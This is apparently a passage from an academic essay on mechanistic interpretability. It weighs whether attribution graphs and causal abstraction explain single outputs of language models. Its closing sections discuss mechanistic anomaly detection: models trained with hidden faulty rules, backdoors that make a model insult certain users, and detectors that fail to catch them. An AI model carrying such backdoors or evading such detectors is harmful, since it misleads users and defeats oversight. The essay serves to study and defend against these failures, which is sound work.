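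A simpler approach is to give a language model descriptions of the features and ask it to group them. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) did this in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* at a cost of 3 to 61 cents a graph, while a researcher needs one to two hours for each. They tested 100 questions like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries, and found a group for the state or country in 97. Doubling these groups made the right answer more likely and removing them made it less likely. This was true even on questions the model got wrong, so some of those mistakes may come from a weak signal for the right state rather than a missing one.

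Separate graphs for individual prompts can also support a general claim. A set of 100 would reveal any prompts that skip the middle step, which an average could hide. It wouldn't show that the step mattered equally each time, or that the rest of the graphs were alike. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that graphs of how a network represents a concept, such as toxicity, vary from prompt to prompt but share a core of features. How much the graphs appear to share also depends on the labels. On arithmetic, Patel and colleagues' labels were too coarse to reveal the structure that earlier work had found.

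### Does a graph answer what-if questions?

In the invented table, setting "Texas" to 0 would lower the total input from 5.5 to 3.1. This answers one of Woodward's what-if questions for the corrected substitute, where attention and errors stay fixed. Suppose the error term of 0.5 is part of the network's signal for Texas that the features failed to capture. Removing Texas from the real network would then remove that 0.5 too, leaving a total of 2.6.

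Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected substitute to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point and becomes less accurate away from it. Hitchcock and Woodward require a generalisation to hold in some neighbourhood of the actual values, so it matters how quickly the substitute loses accuracy. One layer after a small change, the substitute and the real network respond in similar directions (about 0.8, where 1 means identical). Their responses differ considerably more in later layers, especially in size.

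Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of disabling the first feature in the real network. This correlation covers only the size of the effect, since the influence scores don't record its direction. *DifFRACT* (2026) found median correlations between 0.57 and 0.69 for similar graphs of image generators.

Some of the published tests could hardly have failed. If researchers change one feature and keep attention frozen, its direct effect on the next feature follows almost automatically from the fixed weights. Effects further along are more informative, especially effects on the output, so the switch to "Sacramento" is much better evidence than the weakening of "Texas". But to change an answer, researchers often have to set features to negative multiples of their actual values, which is unnatural because a feature's activation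 never normally falls below 0. Such a test shows what happens when "Texas" is pushed far below 0, and the result could differ if "Texas" were merely absent.

So the graph by itself mainly describes what happened, and answering what-if questions requires experiments on the original network. For questions as coarse as "What if the network had represented California?", the graph and the experiments together explain a single output in Woodward's sense.

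Describing what happened is still useful, because disabling components often fails to reveal it. For the main head and its silent backup, a correct graph would include the main head's contribution and omit the backup's, which was 0. Nobody would have to guess which component to hold fixed. But anyone who used that graph to predict the output without the main head would get it wrong, because the graph doesn't show that the backup would take over.

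## Why might control of one network not explain a class of behaviour?

Researchers who can change a network's output from "Austin" to "Sacramento" by altering features they have labelled have some control over the network. In Woodward's theory, such control is most of what an explanation requires. Geiger and colleagues argue that whether it is enough depends on what we want to explain. For one precisely defined behaviour of one system at one time, they find it hard to imagine what more we could demand than a causal abstraction, but people almost never want to explain only that.

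We usually see a small sample of what a system does and want to know what it would do with other inputs. We may also want to know what it would do after further training. The task often has vague boundaries, since nobody can list every text that counts as a good summary. Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who can judge whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation. If the child compares the shapes, compares the faces and then compares the two results, the same procedure should work when arrows replace the faces, as long as the child can tell up from down. If the child fails with arrows, whatever we took to represent "sameness" represents at best the sameness of faces.

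The concern here is that controlling one network may not explain a class of behaviour, whereas the usual worry is that a general explanation may not apply to a particular output. For Geiger and colleagues, explaining one network is the easy case. But that case still covers many inputs, and whether a single output is even easier to explain depends on how freely we may choose the variables.

### Changing the variables

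Trained networks seldom keep each piece of information in its own neuron. Suppose a layer carries two numbers, p and q, and its two neurons hold

n₁ = 0.8p − 0.6q
n₂ = 0.6p + 0.8q

Let p = 0.8n₁ + 0.6n₂ and q = −0.6n₁ + 0.8n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the activations of two neurons. On the base input, p = 1 and q = 0, and on the source input, p = 0 and q = 1. Patching p alone should make both numbers 0, but patching n₁ gives p = −0.12 and q = 0.84. If we rotate the coordinates so that p and q are the axes, we can patch either by itself. This is why a search for high-level variables may fail on single neurons and succeed after a rotation.

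Geiger and colleagues therefore define implementation as "abstraction-under-translation", which has two steps. We first redescribe the network in new variables, so that every old state corresponds to exactly one new state. We then look for a constructive abstraction of the redescribed network. The definition doesn't specify which translations to allow, and one of their examples shows how much this choice matters.

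The example is a circuit that solves the same-or-different task in an odd way:

- D₁ is 1 if A₁ = A₂, and otherwise 0.
- D₂ is 1 if both pairs match or both differ, and otherwise 0.
- The output C is a copy of D₂.

The circuit computes D₂, the final answer, from all four inputs at once, and D₁ has no effect on anything. Let B₁ = D₁, and let B₂ be 1 if D₁ = D₂ and 0 otherwise. Described with B₁ and B₂, the circuit is exactly the familiar model, which compares each pair and then compares the results.

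On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), D₁ = 1 and D₂ = 0, so B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0 and the answer is "different relations". According to the familiar model, setting B₁ to 0 should change the answer to "same relation". To do this in the circuit while keeping B₂ at 0, we have to set D₁ to 0 and D₂ to 1, because B₂ is 0 only when D₁ and D₂ differ. The answer changes as predicted, but only because setting D₂ to 1 overwrites it.

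The two descriptions differ on what caused the output in this one run. In the original variables, D₁ was not a cause, because changing it never affects the output, whatever else we hold fixed. In the new variables, B₁ was a cause, even though it always has the same value as D₁.

### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without limits on the translation, causal abstraction becomes trivial. Any network that meets five conditions implements every algorithm that gives the same outputs:

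- We could in principle list all the inputs one by one, as we can with texts.
- Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some set of activations that would produce it.
- The network is big enough to give every variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

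These conditions are mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if we ignore rounding, the second holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce nearly every token.

The proof constructs the translation one layer at a time:

1. Choose new coordinates so that any single coordinate is enough to identify the layer's whole state. This is possible because the states that can arise form a list, while there are far more real numbers than any list could contain.
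2. Assign a coordinate to each high-level variable. Since the coordinate identifies the state, we can work out from it what the variable's value should be.
3. Patching a coordinate now creates a combination that no ordinary run produces. Work out what the algorithm would output in that case, find an unused state from which the network gives that output, and let the combination stand for that state.

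Suppose one run has the coordinates (1, 1) and another has (2, 2). Patching the first coordinate from the second run into the first gives (2, 1), which has no meaning yet. If the algorithm would output "John" after this patch, we decide that (2, 1) stands for some state that leads to "John". The patch will then produce "John", but we learn nothing from this about how the network normally chooses a name, because we used the algorithm to write the translation.

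Such a translation could be too complicated for anyone to find, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether they could find one by training flexible, non-linear mappings. On a version of the same-or-different task, they reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy with a network whose weights were still random, compared with about 50% for guessing. In a trained network, the type of mapping also affected where the network seemed to do its comparing. Linear mappings worked much less well in the third layer than in the first, but this difference disappeared with non-linear mappings.

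They also used Pythia models on the name task, with a high-level variable for whether the first or second name is the repeated one. The mapping's accuracy was 100% in models of every size with random weights, even though these models can't do the task and don't meet the theorem's fifth condition. In the model with 410 million parameters, the most flexible mapping was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. So the mapping must have supplied some of the skill.

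Geiger and colleagues describe these mappings as strikingly difficult to find in practice. That is true of one algorithm, which stores the first object and does everything else later. Its mapping reached at most 55% accuracy on its own training examples when there were 1.28 million of them, but over 99% when there were only 1,000, presumably by memorising them. In the name task, the mapping was easy to learn, but its accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from its training.

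### An old argument about rocks

Philosophers had already raised this problem. Geiger and colleagues recount that Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that on a naive theory of computation, almost anything computes almost everything. Suppose a rock warming in the sun passes through three states, and a program passes through states P, Q and P. If we label the rock's first and third states "P" and its second "Q", then on the naive theory the rock has run the program.

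David Chalmers replied that a program's state has parts, and that each must correspond to its own part of the physical system. These physical parts must affect one another as the program requires, including in situations that don't arise. The rock fails this test because our labels cover only the states it actually went through, so we don't know what it would have done if its first state had been "Q".

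This reply answers the rock example but not the theorem, because the mappings in the proof give each variable its own coordinate and are correct for every input and every patch between inputs. To exclude them, Chalmers's conditions need a further limit on what may count as a part.

We can still learn about single outputs from the older argument, because the rock's labels were made for one run. If we need to match only one run, we hardly need a clever translation. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules that assign a 0 or 1 to each of the 16 inputs in the same-or-different task. One observed output is compatible with 32,768 of them, and each further input we try halves the number. Even if we settle on a rule, many algorithms may compute it. A patch on the same run helps only if we have limited the mapping in advance. A single run is therefore easy to control but gives us very little evidence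 about which explanation is true, so we have to get most of that evidence from other runs.

### Counting the explanations

The theorem depends on bizarre mappings. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether ordinary mappings leave only one explanation, using networks small enough to search thoroughly. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

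The researchers first looked for circuits that still gave the right answer with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", consistent with its activations. Each circuit had about 536 such interpretations on average, or 45,543 in all. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

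Two explanations can give the right output for every input and still name different intermediate steps. For example, the exclusive or of 1 and 0 is 1. One explanation is that at least one input is 1 and they are not both 1. Another is that the first input is 1 and the second is not, which is one of the two ways to get a 1.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced these numbers, but adding operations beyond about four did not reduce them further. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers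 alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but a network can hold the same value in two places, so both explanations may be right. The task also has only four basic inputs, plus some added noise, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. A language model receives far more varied inputs, but nobody has shown that this variety leaves only one explanation.

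Méloux and colleagues consider whether it matters which of the 159 mappings we choose. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same results. If we only want to predict or change an output, any of the mappings will do. The choice matters more if we want to know which neurons produced the output. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under interventions doesn't settle where the network represents each high-level variable.

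Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that there is one correct explanation, the "ur-explanation", which describes the network's behaviour in terms of the structures the network has learned. Other explanations are faithful to the extent that their intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. This is a better standard than matching outputs, but it depends on which mappings we allow, because we need a mapping before we can compare a step such as "the first pair matches" with a list of activations.

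### Are linear mappings safe?

The most common restriction is to allow only rotations, or linear mappings more generally. This is partly justified because a later layer can easily pick out information that lies along a direction. Linear mappings also did better in the Pythia experiment, where their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own ability and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

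However, small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence can store which symbol comes next as a direction and its position as a magnitude, and a linear mapping can't separate the positions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues call the choice between linear and non-linear mappings a dilemma, because a linear mapping may miss information the network stores, while a non-linear one may find information that isn't there.

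Linear mappings can also find what isn't there, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, have since shown. Imagine a language model with one number, g, that is −1 after "The man" and 1 after "The woman", and another, s, that makes the next verb "is" when negative and "are" when positive. Both subjects are singular, so s = −1 for both. Gender has no effect on the verb. Now describe the model with the coordinates u = g and v = s − g:

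| | g | s | u | v | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man" | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | is |
| "The woman" | 1 | −1 | 1 | −2 | is |
| "The man", with u patched from "The woman" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | are |

Changing the gender coordinate makes the verb plural, although the model never uses gender to choose the verb form. The patch holds v fixed, and because v combines the two numbers, s has to change. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call u a "parasite feature". They prove that such mappings exist whenever inputs fall into two well-separated groups along one direction and another direction controls the output strongly enough. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions. The parasite feature resembles the directions that Makelov and colleagues found, but the pathway it uses need not be dormant, since s controls the verb in normal use.

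A hypothesis that fits the model's ordinary outputs is more worrying than the implausible claim that "The woman" takes a plural verb, which those outputs refute. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and a natural hypothesis is that it has a variable for carrying the one. If we patch that variable from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64, the answer should drop from 91 to 81. Rotations alone didn't find such a variable, but the patches succeeded when Sutter, Yao and colleagues added a small linear adjustment to two of the rotated coordinates.

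They then removed those two coordinates, and the model still got 98.8% of its sums right, compared with 99.1% before. Removing two random coordinates left accuracy at 99.12% on average. So the model hardly needed the variable that apparently controlled its carrying. They acknowledge that backups in the model might have hidden a larger effect. But they could also use the same carry signal to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which is inconsistent with the signal being simply the model's own record of the carry.

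The patch shows that we can make the model answer 81, and the variable has a sensible name and the right value. But this doesn't show that the variable helped to produce 91, so it isn't enough to explain why the model gave that answer.

### Is control all we can ask for?

Geiger and colleagues consider two other restrictions. One is an independent account of representation, which would specify what an activation represents before we look for an algorithm. They use three criteria from Harding's earlier work: the activation must carry the information, the system must use that information for the task, and the activation must be capable of misrepresenting. The parasite feature carries information about gender, but the model doesn't use it to choose the verb. This diagnosis seems right, but we can't establish use by patching through the same mapping, because the parasite passes that test. And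 if an activation gets its meaning only from its causal role, we have to know which causal roles are genuine before we can say what it means.

The other restriction is that the parts we choose must be natural, or, as Geiger and colleagues also put it, "native to how the system works". In the odd circuit, the output reads D₂ and nothing reads D₁, so a variable that has its effect by changing D₂ is clearly not a natural counterpart of D₁. A transformer may have no such obvious set of parts, because each later component reads its own mixture of the same activations.

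Geiger and colleagues point out that both restrictions go beyond interventionism. An interventionist who asks only for control has no reason to reject even the strangest translation, because it gives correct answers to every what-if question in the high-level model and lets us change one variable while leaving the others alone. Geiger and colleagues think the odd circuit does implement the familiar model, and that our reluctance to say so comes from our sense of what makes a good explanation.

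But whether we control the output through B₁ depends on which variables we treat as real. When we set B₁ in the circuit, we also rewrite D₂, which directly fixes the output. If B₁ is another name for D₁, this violates Woodward's condition M2, because the change reaches the output by a route that bypasses B₁. If B₁ and B₂ are the real variables, D₂ is not a separate route and the intervention doesn't violate M2. We can't use the conditions for an intervention to decide which description is right, because they apply only once we have chosen the variables.

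This also casts doubt on the claim that we couldn't ask for more in the narrow case. To explain why the circuit output "different relations" on one run, we can reasonably ask whether the result for the first pair contributed. The two sets of variables imply opposite answers, and we can't use control to choose between them because it is perfect with both.

The choice also has practical consequences for a class of behaviour. Suppose we train both systems to handle arrows. A network that compares each pair separately has to learn which of the four combinations of two arrows match, and can then use the comparison it already makes. The odd circuit computes its answer from all four objects together, so it might have to learn all 16 combinations. The familiar model is an exact abstraction of both, but it would probably predict only the first network's progress. Geiger and colleagues conclude that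 the right restrictions may depend on the kind of system and the kind of task, and that finding them requires some understanding of how the system learns.

### When do two networks share an explanation?

If we allowed every translation, two networks that solve the same task would always share an explanation, because each would implement every algorithm for the task. The question is interesting only with a stricter standard. Sun and Toneva propose that two interpretations are equivalent if any network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can check every possible network, so they compare samples:

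1. Make variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit for the task, which shouldn't affect how it does the task.
2. Measure how well a linear transformation converts one network's activations into another's.
3. Count how often a network is at least as close to its own variant as to the other network.

If the two networks work the same way, this should happen about half the time. With n rounds of two comparisons each, and s the number of times the network's own variant is at least as close, the score is

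1 − |s/n − 1|

For ten rounds, s = 10 gives a score of 1, s = 17 gives 0.3 and s = 20 gives 0.

Sun and Toneva applied this to GPT-2 and Pythia models on the name task. Earlier work had found one circuit in GPT-2 small and medium and a different one across the Pythia models. The scores matched this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them. The largest Pythia model was more than 15 times the size of the smallest, so an explanation found in a small model may sometimes apply to a large one. A few pairs didn't fit the pattern. For example, Pythia-160M was unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 medium, and Sun and Toneva could only guess why.

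They also compared different tasks within GPT-2. When the model predicted closing brackets or the punctuation at the end of a sentence, its activations resembled those for identifying parts of speech more than they did for tokens in general, where the score was 0.48. This result is suggestive, but it is more direct evidence of similar representations than of a shared algorithm.

The method requires researchers to know already which components lie outside the circuit, so it can't replace the first analysis. The name-task comparison also assessed 200 sentences together, so it could miss a few that the two networks handle differently. Even a well-supported explanation of GPT-2 medium's behaviour might therefore fail to explain what GPT-2 small did with one of those sentences.

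## How can one tell whether a general explanation covers a new output?

Suppose researchers have explained how a language model completes sentences like the one about Mary and John, and have tested the explanation on thousands of sentences with American names. The model now reads a sentence about two Chinese poets, Li Bai and Du Fu, and names the right one. The earlier tests covered other inputs, so they don't show that the model found this name in the way the researchers described. The right answer doesn't show it either, since the model could have found the name in another way. A wrong answer wouldn't show that the explanation had failed. For example, the damaged same-or-different network misjudged one of the pairs but still compared its two results correctly.

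The evidence has to come from the new run, and researchers have tried several ways of getting it.

### Predicting mistakes from the inside

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used explanations of this kind to predict which answers would be wrong. They studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks whose mechanisms earlier work had at least partly found: completing the name task, judging whether a price lies in a given range, naming a city's country, answering multiple-choice questions, and obeying an instruction to reveal nothing about Harry Potter. They then changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't affect how the task is done, such as using other names or another currency symbol.

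They call their main method counterfactual simulation. In the name task, the high-level model has a variable for whether the answer is the first or the second name, and distributed alignment search had located the matching part of the activations. To check the answer "Li Bai", where Li Bai comes first, one would:

1. Run the model on the new sentence and store the activation that carries the variable.
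2. Patch it into a run on a sentence that the model handles correctly, such as one where Tom and Anna are working together and Tom gives something away. The unpatched answer is "Anna".
3. Check whether the answer changes to "Tom", as it should if the stored activation means "first".
4. Repeat this with other such sentences, and count how often the prediction holds.

The two main alternatives were the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigned to its own words, and a classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the activation at the end of the prompt. The figures below give the chance that a method ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The confidence figures are for the best of four versions.

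| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Counterfactual simulation | Confidence | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names of Chinese poets | 98% → 83% | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Prices in another currency | 96% → 91% | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| City question in Japanese | 90% → 86% | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.808 |
| Extra, misleading answer option | 65% → 55% | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |
| Reworded Harry Potter question | 97% → 92% | 0.772 | 0.739 | 0.648 |

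Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes tested. Its advantage was smaller on unchanged prompts, and on prices the classifier beat it, 0.955 to 0.907. It also did better than confidence when the task was harder. When the example cities in the prompt came from Vietnam, the model got 89% of countries right, and both methods scored about 0.93. When the examples came from Suriname, the model got 72% right and confidence fell to 0.74, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

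Huang and colleagues also tried reading the variable's value with a classifier, without patching anything. On the sentences about poets, this scored only 0.611, although it used the same variable. So it seems to matter that the activation has the right effect when patched into another run, not just that it looks roughly as it should.

### Right answers and explained answers

These scores measure how well the method predicts correctness, which isn't quite the same as whether the explanation covers an output. In step 3, the expected value can come either from the new sentence or from the model's answer to it. Suppose the model wrongly answers "Du Fu" because it represents the answer as "second". The patch fails if we take the expected value from the sentence, because the activation doesn't match it. If we take the expected value from the model's answer, the patch succeeds, and the explanation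 does cover this mistake. To explain a single output, we need to use the value from the model's answer.

The direction of the patch also matters. Patching the activation from the new run into old runs tests whether the new run computed the variable in a form the old runs can use, but not whether the new run used it. The model might have represented "first" correctly and still have reached "Li Bai" some other way. To check, we can patch "second" from an old run into the new one and see whether the answer changes to "Du Fu". Geiger, Lu and colleagues used both patches as a two-way test to pick out inputs on which an abstraction was exact. A backup mechanism could still hide the variable's effect in the new run, so the second patch is more informative when it changes the answer.

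In the price task, the high-level model checks whether the price is above the lower bound and below the upper one, and answers "yes" if both are true. Huang and colleagues noticed that the model may skip the second check when the first has failed. If so, it produces "no" differently for a price that is too low than for one that is too high, even though one rule correctly gives both answers.

### When the known circuit is idle

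A less demanding test is whether the parts named in the explanation contributed to the new output at all. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) applied this test to 13 language models. Median accuracy was 87% on problems like "44 + 22", 36% on the same problems in English words, and 7% in Italian.

For each model, the researchers found the 1% of units in the MLP blocks that contributed most to its answers in digits, then measured how much those units contributed to each answer in words. The measurement compares the model's own answers to a problem and to its sign-flipped version (44 + 22 and 44 − 22), so it reflects what the model did, even when the model was wrong.

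The answer was almost always wrong when the units contributed little, and more often right, though not reliably so, when they contributed a lot. In English, the median correlation between contribution and correctness across models was 0.38. In Llama-3.1-8B, the model's uncertainty about its next token predicted correctness about as well as the units' contribution did in English, and better in Spanish and Italian.

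An idle circuit is fairly good evidence that the explanation from digits doesn't apply, unless the model was following the same procedure with other parts. An active circuit is weaker evidence that it does apply, and de Varda and colleagues say that they can't infer which computation the shared units perform. (A related score from Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, ranks whole image classifiers by how well they will do in new domains, which doesn't help with one output.)

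### Three ways to test a hypothesis on one run

Causal scrubbing and locally consistent abstraction are alternatives to interchange interventions for testing a high-level model. Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, replaces activations only with ones that should leave the high-level variables unchanged. If the hypothesis is that only the position of the repeated name matters, we may replace an activation with one from any sentence where the repeated name is in the same position, and the output should stay the same. Locally consistent abstraction checks one step at a time. It translates a step's input activations into high-level values, applies the high-level rule, and compares the result with what the network computed at that step.

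The three methods provide different evidence about a single run. An interchange intervention can show that a variable in the explanation affected the output, and scrubbing can show that the details the explanation leaves out did not affect it. The local check shows that each step followed the stated rule, but not what would have happened if an earlier value had been different.

They can therefore disagree. Take a network that copies its input x, which is 0 or 1, in two places and averages the copies:

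a = x, b = x
y = (a + b)/2

Suppose the hypothesis is that a carries the input to the output and b plays no part. The new input is 1, so y = 1.

- **Interchange intervention.** If we set a to its value on the input 0, the hypothesis predicts y = 0. The network gives 0.5, so the hypothesis fails.
- **Causal scrubbing.** The hypothesis treats b as irrelevant, so we may take b from any input. If we take it from the input 0, y falls to 0.5 when it should have stayed at 1, and the hypothesis fails again.
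- **Local consistency.** On the ordinary run, a is 1 and y is 1, as the rule requires. The hypothesis passes.

The local check's explanation here, "the output was 1 because a was 1", is true, since y would otherwise have been 0.5, but it leaves out half of the mechanism.

Causal scrubbing normally compares averages over many inputs, which could hide the failure. If both inputs are equally common, the average output is 0.5 with or without scrubbing. To test one run, we have to compare its outputs before and after scrubbing.

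Scrubbing can also be the most lenient of the three. Suppose a network computes y = a + b, where a = x₁ and b = x₂, and someone claims that a and b each hold both inputs and that the output averages the two sums. Under this hypothesis, every detail of the input matters at both a and b, so scrubbing allows only replacements that change nothing, and the hypothesis passes. An interchange intervention refutes it. With base input (1, 3) and source input (4, 5), patching a gives 4 + 3 = 7, whereas the hypothesis predicts (9 + 4)/2 = 6.5. The hypothesis also fails the local check, because a holds only x₁.

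### Flagging outputs that normal behaviour doesn't explain

Sometimes it is enough to know that the network didn't produce a new output in the usual way, even if we don't know how it did. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 proposal from the Alignment Research Center, starts from a model that predicts what security cameras will show. In the trusted examples, a diamond appears on camera because it is still in the vault. On a new input, the model again predicts a picture of the diamond, but a thief has replaced the diamond with a fake. The proposal is to find the normal reason for the prediction and test whether it applies to the new input.

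The talk *Heuristic Arguments* describes one version of the test. Researchers would first find features of the activations that explain why the model does well on trusted inputs. They would then use only those features to predict how well it does on a new input. If the features predict the model's success, its behaviour counts as normal. Otherwise, the output is suspect.

Whether an explanation covers a new output depends on what counts as the same reason. In one of ARC's examples, a model is asked whether at least one of two statements is true. It answers "yes" in the trusted cases because it treats the first statement as true, and in the new case because it treats the second as true. The rule "yes if either is true" covers all these answers, while "yes because the first is true" covers only the trusted ones. A description that is too coarse may let dangerous outputs pass as normal, while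 one that is too fine will cause harmless outputs to be flagged. For example, GPT-2 small uses somewhat different signals for the two name orders, so a detector that had seen only one order might flag every sentence with the other.

ARC didn't yet have a satisfactory definition of an explanation, and experiments so far have mostly used statistics to compare new runs with trusted ones. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained certain names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained others. They trained detectors on easy questions with the first kind of name, then tested whether the detectors could tell the two kinds of run apart on hard questions with new names.

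No detector worked for every model and task. The best ones were nearly perfect on arithmetic, but on the other tasks, detectors for Llama 3.1 8B averaged between 0.42 and 0.53, where guessing scores 0.5. Llama hadn't properly learned the faulty rule in some of these tasks, but the detectors also did badly on city populations and sentiment, where it had.

Questions on which the correct and faulty rules agree are especially relevant because the answer doesn't show how the model reached it. For Mistral 7B, a detector that measured how far activations lay from the trusted average scored 0.83 on these questions, slightly higher than on the rest. But it may have been responding to the kind of name rather than the kind of reasoning. Detection was usually easier in an earlier version with one fixed name for each rule, and Johnston and colleagues suspect that the detectors were using the name itself.

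Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, don't compare activations at all. They make many small random changes to the weights and record how each change affects the model's performance on trusted examples and its tendency to repeat the new output. If two outputs depend on the same weights, these effects should rise and fall together. For example, suppose an image model's score for "airplane" is

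score = w₁ × wings + w₂ × checkerboard

where the second term is a backdoor, a hidden response that an attacker has trained into the model. Ordinary pictures of airplanes depend on w₁. A picture of a frog with a checkerboard in the corner gets the same label through w₂, so random changes to the two weights affect the two pictures independently.

This method scored at least 0.98 in every test on language models with backdoors. In one test, the model insulted users whose biography implied that they were software engineers, and the best method based on activations reached only 0.76. However, the insult was the same every time and nothing like a normal answer, so the output itself was suspicious. The image experiments are closer to our problem because a backdoor in them can produce an ordinary label. The method averaged 0.93, and the best alternative 0.83, on a measure that rewards stopping attacks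 without losing accuracy, where 1 is best.

Keenan and colleagues need a set of examples where they trust both the answer and the mechanism, so someone must already know that the network produced those outputs in the normal way. Even then, a low correlation shows only that the trusted examples don't account for the new output, and we still have to find out what does.

### What a certificate covers

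Statistical guarantees may seem to offer a way around all this. Asiaee's method, certified interventional fidelity, gives a range that contains the true value of a score with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The score is

θ = average of Y(X, I), with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π

where Y is the result of one test, between 0 and 1, D is the stated mix of inputs and Π the stated mix of interventions. The guarantee is therefore about an average over both.

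Researchers can check the range after every test and stop when they are satisfied, although doing so would invalidate an ordinary confidence interval. They can also test suspected failures more often, as long as they reweight the results. If one kind of patch makes up 10% of Π but 40% of the tests, each of its results has a weight of one quarter.

What such a certificate establishes depends heavily on Π. In a network that reads handwritten digits, Asiaee merged a layer's 512 units into 256 and compared the smaller network with the original. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the two networks agreed 98.4% of the time, and 93 tests were enough to certify at least 90% agreement. When each unit had a 50% chance, the networks agreed only 55.9% of the time.

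In GPT-2 small, Asiaee started from altered sentences and reset selected attention heads to their values on the original sentences. Restoring three name-mover heads recovered 96.4% of the gap between the two names on average, and 840 tests certified a recovery of at least 95%. But in Gong and colleagues' experiment, disabling the three main name-mover heads barely reduced the gap. Someone who inferred from the certificate that a particular "Mary" depended on those heads could therefore easily be wrong.

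The certificate applies to the sentence about Li Bai only if that sentence belongs to D, and even then the explanation may fail on it, because the score is an average. We could instead restrict D to this sentence and average only over interventions. By Asiaee's simplest formula, estimating the score to within five percentage points would then take about 740 patched runs. If 300 randomly drawn patches all matched the high-level model, we could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such patches fail on this sentence.

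A high-level model may score perfectly on one sentence without identifying what caused the output. A model that leaves out a silent backup can still pass every test on its own variables. To show that the main head produced this output, we have to hold the backup at its actual value, and no Π defined on that model's variables contains that intervention.
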